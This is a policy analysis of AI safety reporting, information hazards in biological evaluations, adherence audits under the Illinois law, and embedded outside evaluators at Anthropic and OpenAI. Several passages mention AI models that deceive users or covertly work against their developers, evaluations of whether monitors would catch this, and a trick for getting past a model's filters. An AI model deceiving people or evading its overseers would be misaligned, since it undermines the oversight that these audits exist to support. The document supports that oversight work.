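New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, broadly follows California's approach by requiring published safety frameworks and incident reports, but it sets a shorter reporting deadline. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said large developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. If the Medicare breach had qualified and OpenAI had made that determination on 12 August, the report would have been due on 15 August. Because the 72 hours start only at that determination, a company that took three weeks to decide whether something was an incident could report it later, so the state will need to monitor how long companies take to decide.

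New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is still small for a company of this size. The more useful addition may be a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will oversee and assess large developers and publish annual reports. In California, developers' reports go to an emergency agency with many other duties. If New York hires people who understand the tests, the reports developers submit there are more likely to have a competent reader.

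## Reporting dangerous-capability tests without spreading dangerous knowledge

California and the European Union both let companies keep some details of their safety tests from the public. To check a company's conclusion about whether a model crossed a danger threshold, an outsider needs to know the test questions, the score that would have counted as dangerous and the model's score. In biology, some of this information could help someone make a weapon. But a company can also cite that danger to hide a poor test or an awkward result, and readers will struggle to tell whether it had a good reason to withhold the details.

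### Three reasons for secrecy

An information hazard is a risk that arises from true information becoming known. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples detailed information about acquiring a chemical or biological weapon and little-known facts about specific pathogens. A report can also do harm by alerting would-be attackers to what AI can do, even if it teaches them no biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) calls these attention hazards. A company can redact the dangerous details in a hazardous passage and show the full text only to people who can keep it secure. Delaying publication rarely helps, because instructions for making a weapon will still work in two years.

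Companies also want to avoid spoiling their tests. If the questions appear online, later models may learn the answers in training and then score well from memory, a problem known as contamination. Contamination doesn't justify withholding the scores, the number of questions or how the answers were marked. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) that publishing a single question carries much less risk than publishing the whole test. The company can release the rest when it stops using the test, provided the questions aren't hazardous.

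Trade secrets are another reason to withhold details of a test. Testers draw out a model's full abilities with carefully written prompts, extra tools and sometimes further training, a process called elicitation, and a rival could copy a good method. But the company loses little by showing the method to someone who isn't a competitor, and the secret usually becomes less valuable as rivals catch up.

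These reasons are easy to conflate. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on frameworks advises firms to consider publishing information about their tests "as appropriate", and mentions security risks, information hazards and contamination in one sentence without distinguishing them. If Heron's developer says only that its biology test is "sensitive", outsiders cannot tell whether to ask for a redacted question, wait until the company retires the test, or send in an auditor.

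### The STREAM standard

STREAM sets out what a company should include when it reports results from a chemical or biological benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks that yields a score. McCaslin and colleagues revised drafts of STREAM using comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

The 28 criteria cover the threat the test relates to, how its designers built and marked it, how testers elicited the model's abilities, how the model scored, how people or other models scored, and how the company interpreted the results. Most require routine details, such as the number of questions and which safeguards were on. The criteria on interpretation are more uncomfortable for the company, which has to describe what results would have changed its mind, how long its safety team had to consider the results before release, and what its staff disagreed about.

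A grader gives each criterion one point, half a point or nothing. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. They grade only the reporting, so a company could get full marks for an honest description of a bad test. This is sensible, since readers could see from the description that the test was bad. But a company could leave out a test that went badly, and graders who had only the report would probably never know.

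STREAM doesn't require companies to publish anything they believe would be dangerous or would reveal proprietary methods. A company can redact most of an example question and its answer. In McCaslin and colleagues' specimen, the question asks for a laboratory protocol, with the pathogen's name blacked out, and the answer consists mostly of labelled gaps, such as four missing steps of about 600 words. Readers can't learn any dangerous biology from this, but they can see that the test requires a long, detailed procedure rather than a textbook fact. The specimen also puts the question at the 54th percentile for difficulty, so readers know it is fairly typical.

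If redaction isn't enough, the company can omit the detail and still earn the credit, as long as it gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and confirms in the report that it has done so. The independent party then supplies an attestation, a statement about the material it has seen. The standard leaves the content of that statement fairly open, so an institute could write only that it had received the prompts, which would be nearly worthless. A statement confirming that the elicitation followed best practice, as Reed and colleagues recommend, would be far more useful.

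Even the sample report relies on evidence that readers can't see. Its fictional company assessed 12 threat scenarios and counts the results as important evidence, but publishes none of the details. Six government experts vouch for the company's conclusion, which is much better than nothing, but readers who distrust those experts have no other way to check it.

### What three companies left out

Reed and colleagues, all of whom had worked on STREAM, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM came out.

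Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met fully. No single report met nearly as many. Counting partial passes, OpenAI's met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19.

The need for secrecy explains little of what developers leave out of their test reports. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from published papers, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the others (although on one test the humans had taken a harder version). Those scores were already public, so including them in the report would not have helped an attacker.

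OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks one right answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, where the model must find every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so OpenAI was hardly hiding anything. But OpenAI could have added a sentence about the limits of the easier format, so that readers would know the tie might mean very little.

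None of the three reports included an example question, full details of elicitation or a concrete account of which results would have changed its conclusion. Information hazards are a weak excuse for the missing questions, because OpenAI had already published redacted questions in 2024, and the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies themselves, had recommended in March 2025 that reports include one question with the hazardous parts removed. Anthropic's report described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, which one redacted question would have made much clearer.

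Companies have a stronger case for keeping elicitation methods secret, since a good method could help attackers as well as rivals. There is almost no case for hiding which results would have changed a company's decision, because a statement like "we would have decided differently if the model had beaten specialists on two of these tests" doesn't help anyone make a weapon. Companies probably leave this out because they prefer to weigh all the evidence together and dislike committing themselves in advance. Reed and colleagues accept that this can be reasonable, and ask only for an indicative set of results that the company can revise.

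These scores come from three reports published in a single spring, so they are a poor guide to what companies publish now. They also leave out human trials like the one with Heron's sixty volunteers, because the first version of STREAM is for benchmarks. For human trials, McCaslin and colleagues provisionally advise disclosing as much about the design as is safe.

### One test, four audiences

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving different audiences different versions of a report, as the UK government also proposed in 2023. Under this "differential disclosure", only governments receive details of how a developer builds and deploys its models. Information about risks and safeguards also goes to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own.

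Suppose Heron's developer also gives the model a written test with 120 questions, 90 on ordinary laboratory work and 30 on dangerous pathogens. Heron gets 69 right (57.5%), and specialists who take the same test average 72 (60%). The company decided beforehand that Heron would count as dangerous only if it beat the specialists, so it reports a reassuring result. But Heron did much better than the specialists on the pathogen questions, which matter most, getting 24 right when they averaged 15. Its total was lower because it got 45 of the ordinary questions right, while the specialists averaged 57.

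The company might share the test like this:

| Audience | What it receives | What it can conclude | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Number and format of questions, both total scores, the line set in advance, one redacted question | Heron did slightly worse than specialists overall | Whether the total hides a difference between topics |
| Other developers | The same, plus scores by topic, elicitation methods and safeguards | Heron beats specialists on dangerous questions, and their own models might too | How the company trained Heron |
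| Government | All of the above, plus the full questions and a list of the biology data used in training | Whether the 30 questions concern real obstacles to making a weapon, and whether other companies' models are close behind | Whether the company reported its results honestly, unless officials check |
| Auditor under confidentiality | The full questions, all of Heron's answers and the test records, with permission to rerun a sample | Whether the public account is accurate and fair | How Heron compares with models the auditor hasn't examined |

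The public numbers are accurate but lead readers to the wrong conclusion. The company could fix this by publishing the scores by topic, which contain no biology. Its best argument against this is that the scores would advertise Heron to attackers. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that disclosure may depend on the result, so a company whose model has crossed a threshold might publish little more than the overall level of risk. But it also reports that some experts want more openness when a company claims its model lacks a dangerous ability.

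Heron's developer claims this. If the scores by topic would attract attackers, the company should doubt its own determination, and if they wouldn't, it has no good reason to hide them. The 30 dangerous questions are different because they could be hazardous no matter how badly Heron answered them.

Other developers could learn from the scores that their own models need the same test. To protect a company's reputation, Kolt and colleagues suggest removing its name from some of the information rivals receive, though they concede that rivals may guess the name from the tests. Their scheme also risks spreading hazards too widely, because participating developers would receive the results of bug bounties, which could presumably include a working trick for getting past Heron's filters. The Frontier Model Forum would limit that trick to those who need to act on it, such as the developer, the evaluator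 and national security agencies.

The two schemes differ because Kolt and colleagues mainly aim to keep development details from competitors, while the Frontier Model Forum sorts information mostly by how much it could help an attacker. A company should check each detail for both commercial value and potential for misuse, since a harmless training method may be worth millions to a rival and a dangerous technique may have no commercial value.

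In this example, officials receive more information than other developers do. Kolt and colleagues want these officials to be independent and able to keep the material secure, and suggest sending the most dangerous findings to only some agencies. An auditor can choose which answers to read, and so can more easily catch a company that reports its results selectively.

### How rubrics treat withheld detail

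The comprehensiveness test in the rubric by Alaga and colleagues makes no exception for hazardous detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* does allow redactions in risk models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an AI system could lead to a catastrophe. A company can earn full credit for publishing its risk models with potentially dangerous information redacted, as long as it also publishes its method, the experts involved and a list of the scenarios. This criterion is worth 4% of the total score, and no company got more than half marks for it. It doesn't require anyone to check the redactions, although a separate criterion worth 2% rewards review of the risk models by independent experts who are accountable for their opinions.

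The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to share fully specified threat models only with trusted contacts, and to keep those for the gravest threats mostly private. A company that follows this advice could lose marks for transparency, but redaction can probably satisfy both the advice and the rubric. For partial credit under STREAM, a company need only name the type of attacker, the means of attack and the abilities that would make the model useful. It could publish that much without describing how to carry out any step.

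STREAM is stricter about withheld details, giving a company credit for one only if an independent party has received it. This seems the best of these approaches because it neither punishes a company for withholding dangerous knowledge nor relies on the company alone to decide what counts as dangerous.

In its framework, Microsoft promises publication "with care taken to minimize information hazards". That aim is reasonable, but readers can't tell from the phrase when the company has withheld too much. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Microsoft 75% for its commitment to share test results and 0% for publishing risk models. The 75% is defensible in a scheme that measures whether a commitment exists. A grader using STREAM would have to wait for a model report to see what Microsoft had left out.

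### Checking a claim of secrecy

Outsiders can often judge whether secrecy is justified by the kind of detail a company withholds, even though they cannot check the exact words under a redaction. For example, no company can plausibly say that revealing the number of questions in a test would help a terrorist. Outsiders can also compare companies. If one developer has published its human baselines without trouble, another needs a better reason than "security" for leaving them out.

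A duty to explain redactions, like California's, makes such arguments easier. The duty would help more if companies had to say whether they were worried about a hazard, contamination or a trade secret. A biologist could then dispute the hazard, and the company could give a date for releasing questions it had withheld only to protect the test. But a true explanation can still leave readers misinformed. Heron's developer could honestly say that it omitted the scores by topic to avoid attracting attackers, and the public would still believe that Heron was worse than the specialists.

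Only someone who has seen the full results could correct that. Anthropic's policy already has outside reviewers say whether its redactions are reasonable, but for Heron, what the company asked them would matter a great deal. Reviewers might fairly agree that the scores by topic are sensitive, but if they were also asked whether those scores would change a reader's conclusion, they would have to say yes, and the company would then have to rewrite its report or explain why it hadn't. An attestation should therefore cover both points, along with a list of every test the company ran, so that the company can't quietly drop the worst one.

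Companies can protect the threshold between safe and dangerous scores more simply by filing it with an outside body before the test. STREAM gives credit for this, and the outside body can later confirm that the company didn't change the threshold after seeing the results. Filing would not have prevented the error by Heron's developer, which set its threshold in advance but applied it to the wrong total.

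Delayed disclosure suits some secrets much better than others. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a company could share details of a specific vulnerability with more people once it has fixed the flaw, or after a set time such as 12 months. Waiting for the fix makes sense, but a set time is harder to defend because an unrepaired flaw is just as dangerous after 12 months. Delay works well for harmless questions from a retired test and for trade secrets that rivals have since worked out. But delayed details come too late for someone who wants to know whether a model released this week is safe, so the company would still need an attestation at launch.

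Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, and they suggest shielding companies from liability for what they report. Graders can't offer legal protection, but they can avoid discouraging tests by scoring a company that runs a hard test and withholds part of the results above one that never ran the test.

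## Independent audits of adherence: voluntary reviews and the Illinois law

A company can report its test results honestly and still break many of the commitments in its safety framework. Adherence auditors look for such breaches by comparing the framework with the company's records, its systems and what its staff say. So far, these audits have been voluntary. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York does.

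### Auditing one promise

Suppose Heron's developer has promised to retest every flagship model for dangerous biology abilities at least every six months. Before looking at any evidence, the auditor has to settle whether the six months run from the model's release or from its last test, and whether a retest counts if staff started it on time but finished three weeks late. Otherwise, the company will prefer whichever answers let it pass.

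The auditor then turns the promise into specific things to check. Homewood and colleagues call these controls, meaning policies, processes or technical measures that modify a risk. For the retests, the controls might be a named person who schedules the tests, a written test plan, and a committee that discusses every result. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a promise to keep a safety case (a company's argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release, with five controls that include two named monitors and a quarterly review of the threats. A company could have all five in place and still have a safety case that is wrong, so a good auditor would also ask whether the controls are likely to work.

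Homewood and colleagues sort the possible evidence into four kinds. For the retests, an auditor might request the following:

| Kind of evidence | What the auditor requests | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation chart, committee minutes | Someone is in charge of retests, and the committee discussed the results |
| Procedural | Test plan, approval emails, internal reports | Staff planned the retest, finished it by a certain date and got approval |
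| Operational | Interviews with testers, their messages, a chance to watch a retest | How staff really run and mark the test |
| Technical | Raw answers, system logs, access to the model | Which version staff tested, and whether the score is right |

Technical evidence is the most convincing but also among the most sensitive. Meeting minutes and emails are easier to hand over, but they mostly record what people said they had done.

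A company with five flagship models has to run only about ten retests a year, so the auditor can check all of them. For daily tasks, the auditor has to check a sample. Suppose the company also promises to check its biology filter every day, and the auditor picks 25 of the year's 365 records at random. If the filter was off for 30 days, there is an 89% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. If it was off for only three days, the chance is 19%. The records also have to show the filter's actual state, because an engineer could tick a box every morning without checking the filter.

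Finally, the auditor writes up the gaps and gives an opinion. The opinion can be a pass or fail, a grade such as "partially compliant" for each commitment, or a statement that there was too little information to decide. Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusion. They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. If Heron's developer replaced its testing team in January, readers could no longer learn much about the next retest from an opinion based on the old team's work.

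### A pass that hides a bad test

In March, staff give Heron the 120-question written test from the previous section, using a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. It gets 69 right, including 24 of the 30 questions on dangerous pathogens. In September, a new engineer gives the same test to the version that customers use. It refuses all 30 pathogen questions, which the engineer marks as wrong, and scores 45. The committee welcomes the lower score as evidence that Heron has become less capable, but the refusals account for the entire drop.

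An auditor who checks only procedure would pass this retest because it took place within six months, the right team ran the right test, and the committee discussed the result. But the score fell only because of the refusals, and Heron's knowledge of pathogens has not decreased since March.

An auditor who checks substance would ask whether the September result supports the committee's conclusion. The auditor could find out in an afternoon by reading the raw answers, a quarter of which are refusals, but would need to know why refusals matter, which an accountant might not.

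How much a procedural audit can catch depends partly on how the company worded its promise. If the framework said that staff must retest a version that doesn't refuse, even an accountant with no knowledge of biology could compare the version numbers and report a breach. Companies can write checkable steps like this one for many known mistakes, but not for the new mistakes that people may make with new models.

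### Three designs for a voluntary review

Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of ambition for a company commissioning a review. The Big Four are the accounting firms KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four firm | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with specialists in several fields |
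| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | All four kinds |
| Standard | The framework as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary of the report |
| Delays if the company falls short | None | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in more areas |
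| Timing | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Companies can combine options from different columns, although some combinations make little sense. For example, there's no point in hiring an evaluation firm to review organisation charts.

The minimalist review is of very little use to outsiders. At Heron's developer, an accounting firm would confirm that somebody is in charge of retests and that a committee exists. The company would then announce that it had undergone an independent review, although the firm had never seen the September answers. Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that structural evidence gives limited assurance and that a mistaken pass can create a false sense of security, but they suggest this design as a feasible first step. It might be useful inside the company as practice for a proper review. Announcing it could do more harm than good, because many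 readers would assume that the reviewers had checked the tests.

The comprehensive design is much more likely to catch serious lapses. For example, Anthropic's contractor chats went without a biological weapons filter for eleven months, as described earlier. A yearly check on a random date would have had an eleven in twelve chance of falling within that period. But to find the lapse, the auditor would have had to examine the live system, and contractors' traffic as well as customers', because minutes and policy documents would probably have shown nothing wrong.

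Finding a suitable reviewer is difficult. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four accounting firms high on compliance work and on handling secrets but low on AI expertise. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research have that expertise, but as of 2025, Homewood and colleagues wrote, they had never done a compliance review. A joint team would fill both gaps but raise a conflict of interest. Homewood and colleagues advise against using reviewers who sell the company other services, including model evaluations, and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay Apollo Research for testing. A firm in that position would be auditing a customer, and possibly its own tests.

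Staff may also withhold information from reviewers, such as the fact that a test was skipped, because their pay depends on the company's value or because they fear retaliation. But Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior managers. Private interviews make such disclosures more likely, which is a good reason to prefer review designs that include interviews.

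Companies will object to the security risk of audits, but they can reduce it by having auditors read the most sensitive files in a supervised room and logging everything they open. One study cited in the paper found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020, or about twelve a year across all of those firms. That rate is a better argument for controlling what auditors take out than for refusing them access.

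### What each level of assurance supports

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which are meant to show how much an auditor could see. Without that information, readers learn little from the word "audited".

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. An auditor of Heron's developer might conclude that the version the company supplied got 69 questions right under the conditions the company described. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public material, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the organisation. They might conclude that the company generally runs its retests on the right version and that the September retest was an exception.

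At AAL-3 auditors rely even less on the company's word, but only at AAL-4 could they rule out a second set of test results that the company never showed them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for the most capable systems in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At either level, readers would therefore still have to trust the company not to lie in a way that good auditors would miss.

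This is less damning than it sounds, because auditors at AAL-2 could catch many honest mistakes. The September mistake was an honest one, as are most missed deadlines and forgotten filters. For now, whistleblowers are probably better placed than auditors to expose a company that falsifies its logs.

### The promises of G42 and Anthropic

By May 2025, two companies had promised outside reviews of their adherence to their safety frameworks, according to Homewood and colleagues. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, promised a review every year, and Anthropic promised a review of procedural compliance roughly every year. A reviewer working to Anthropic's terms could find that staff had missed a retest, but might have to approve the retest that Heron's developer ran in September.

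Neither promise is evidence that a review took place. Before counting either as kept, an outsider should find out who did the review, what period it covered and what the reviewer concluded.

METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports can't replace an adherence review, because METR assessed the company's conclusions and did not check its compliance with the policy clause by clause. A company could reach a sound conclusion even after skipping steps its policy requires.

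Anthropic and OpenAI have more experience with audits of information security than with audits of adherence to their safety frameworks. Anthropic is certified under ISO 27001, an international security standard, and OpenAI's framework commits it to outside audits of its security controls. Both already share some detailed security information under confidentiality agreements. This makes it hard to argue that auditors can't work safely inside an AI company, but security certification doesn't cover whether the company retested its models.

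### What Illinois requires

Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in early July 2026. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), so its audit requirement had support from both parties.

Earlier attempts to require audits in California and New York had failed. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a yearly audit from 2026. The state's Attorney General could have asked for the auditor's unredacted report, according to LegiPlex's summary. Advocates later tried to include audit requirements in the California and New York laws that did pass, but those clauses did not make it into the final versions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

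The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the three states' laws as very similar in scope and substance apart from the audit, so the duty should cover roughly the same handful of companies as California's law. It begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

Law firms differ slightly on what the auditor examines. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, says the audit covers compliance with the Illinois law. Wilson Sonsini says it covers compliance with the law's requirements for safety frameworks. On Wilson Sonsini's narrower reading, an auditor might never check whether the company reported incidents on time or protected its whistleblowers.

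Either way, a missed retest should count as a breach, because the law requires a developer to follow its own published framework. The September retest is harder to judge. A compliance audit is mainly about whether the company did what it had to do, and the company did retest Heron. A bold auditor could argue that testing the wrong version does not count as a retest, but a more cautious auditor would probably accept it, and the company might prefer to hire that auditor the next year.

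The law tries to limit that sort of caution. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law sets detailed requirements for auditors' competence and for screening out conflicts of interest, and McDermott notes restrictions on financial ties. But the developer still chooses and hires the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose further safeguards, including standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

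The developer must publish the audit results, within 30 days according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It may redact some material, and the law also exempts certain information from public records requests. The published version will be more useful if it still describes any noncompliance, for example that the company retested two models three months late, than if it only gives the number of instances.

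Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, and penalties can reach $3 million per violation, according to the Daily Herald. For a company with billions in revenue, the published finding may well do more harm than the fine.

Lawmakers moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 during the negotiations. After hearing concerns from Anthropic and others, they also clarified who may carry out an audit, what it should include and how to protect proprietary information. Anthropic had a slight conflict of interest because it faces the audits itself, but clearer rules on auditors' qualifications benefit everyone.

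The delay is defensible because few firms can do this work now. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the first auditors should also have up to a year of records to examine. But outsiders may not see a compulsory audit report until well into 2028, and by then the companies will probably have replaced all of today's models.

### California's auditors and the White House accord

California has started with rules for auditors. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on outside assessment in 2026. SB 813 establishes how third-party organisations can assess AI systems and models for compliance with state law. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. As CIO Dive describes them, neither law requires developers to commission an audit.

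The registry could still be useful. Under the bill as CalMatters summarises it, the state agency that runs the registry could investigate an auditor, remove it from the list and refer it to the Attorney General. These powers would give auditors a reason not to pass everything a client shows them. But the agency would first have to detect overly generous audits, which look much like accurate audits of well-run companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a more active body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, which would set standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

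The two states' approaches complement each other because Illinois creates demand for audits and California creates a way to identify and discipline auditors. A developer could pick an auditor from California's list for its Illinois audit, but it would still have to check that the auditor met Illinois's criteria.

The federal government has so far chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, and work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal, 2026). An independent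 committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

This clause is better than an ordinary adherence audit in one respect, which is that it covers whether safeguards work and isn't limited to those the company promised. If engineers at Heron's developer switched off a filter that the framework never mentioned, an adherence auditor might have no breach to report, but an auditor working under the accord should still notice that it was off.

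In most other respects the clause is weak. The company decides what "as intended" means, and the phrase "auditor or evaluator" might let it satisfy the clause with an outside test of a single model. The clause sets no schedule and doesn't require the company to publish anything. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Until those standards exist, two companies could both meet the clause with very different amounts of scrutiny.

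According to the accord, it may make sense to turn these steps into law. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. These reports would address the risk that auditors lose their independence over time as they come to depend on a few large clients.

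According to Cybersecurity Dive, the two representatives' earlier and much longer draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have had a federal body certify the auditors. Roll Call reported that it would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress passed a similar clause before 2028, it could stop the Illinois audits before the first one. Whether that would be a loss would depend on how demanding the federal audit was.

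### The reward for vague promises

The main objection to adherence audits is that they punish companies for being specific, which also applies to California's penalties for breaking a framework. Suppose Heron's developer promises to tighten security within "a reasonable period" and takes four months, while a rival promises to do it within 30 days and takes 35. The auditor finds that only the rival broke its framework, although the rival was more than three times as fast. With fines and bad headlines at stake, the rival's lawyers will suggest removing the 30-day deadline from the next version.

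Real frameworks have posed this problem for auditors. Homewood and colleagues point out that in its first framework, OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative" and said it would keep refining them. If OpenAI had moved a threshold just before a release, an auditor would have struggled to tell whether that was a breach or a promised refinement. In its 2025 framework, Anthropic said that it "may" seek outside experts' views before a final decision, so it would have complied whether or not it sought them.

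The law can set minimum content for frameworks so that companies can't escape an audit by promising nothing. Illinois does this to some extent. According to LegiScan, a framework must address how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, its cybersecurity and internal governance, outside evaluations, and the risks from using its own models internally. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the framework must describe how the company secures unreleased model weights and makes sure that staff implement the framework. As in California, a developer must also publish its reasons for any material change, so a company that deleted a deadline from its framework would have to explain why.

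These rules require companies to address every topic on the list, but a company can do so with vague sentences like "we retest models as appropriate". Lawmakers could require a number, such as a maximum interval between tests, and let the company choose it. Auditors could then check whether the company kept its promise, and the state wouldn't have to set the interval itself. A company could still choose five years, but critics could easily see that and object.

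Auditors can also expose vagueness themselves. Homewood and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to list the commitments that need more precise wording. Suppose each framework contains 20 commitments. The published results might show that the rival kept 19 and broke one, while Heron's developer kept 11, broke none and had nine that were too vague to audit. Few readers would think that Heron's developer had done better. This remedy takes little effort and needs no new theory of AI risk, but it works only if the auditor publishes the breakdown, because a single overall rating of "compliant" would hide the nine vague commitments.

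The most thorough response is to audit the substance of a company's practices, not only its adherence to its framework. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare those practices with industry best practice and applicable regulations as well as the company's own policies, and to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's. An auditor could then say that four months was too slow, whatever the framework meant by "reasonable". But best practice is still unsettled, so two competent auditors might disagree about the same company, and an audit firm could end up setting safety policy for an industry that pays its fees.

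A narrower kind of substantive audit avoids much of this. The auditor would ask only whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion, which requires some expertise but no agreement about how much risk is acceptable. Such an audit would catch the problem with the September retest, because 30 refusals are no evidence that Heron knows less about pathogens. It wouldn't help with the four months, where the evidence is clear and the dispute is about what the company should have promised.

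## Embedded evaluators and the conditions for independent scrutiny

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As a first step, he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, meaning outside evaluators with continuing access inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that OpenAI would do the same. He promised the evaluators "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

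Outsiders had tested both companies' models before. Since GPT-4, OpenAI had given specialist groups early versions of its models so they could test for a particular kind of risk using their own methods. These testers might find that a model deceives its users, but the cause could lie in training data they never see or in a decision an engineer made months earlier, both of which an embedded evaluator can investigate.

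Meaningful scrutiny by embedded evaluators depends on five conditions: independence in selection and pay, sufficient access, competence and time, freedom to publish, and findings that come early enough to change a decision. Anthropic says outside evaluators need expertise, independence, access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), which covers every condition except the last.

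### What the two companies have set up

Anthropic was the first company to announce embedded evaluators. On 15 October it said that six METR employees had company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The top tier, which so far contains only METR, adds employee-like access.

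SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research and two other research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. The table shows the main terms at both companies. "Alignment" means how far a model does what its developers intend, and a "checkpoint" is a version of a model saved partway through training.

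| Evaluator | What it examines | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Similar to the company's risk teams, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No company veto; redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
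| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training based on rewards | Checkpoints, samples of the model's behaviour and monitoring records from that run | After redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in the company's alignment tests | Approved models, documents and researchers | After redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

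In the thezvi blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed OpenAI's choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fall short of what Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which are much weaker than Altman's pledge. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. The published terms support his account on access, though he may be biased against the company that fired him.

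### Independence in selection and pay

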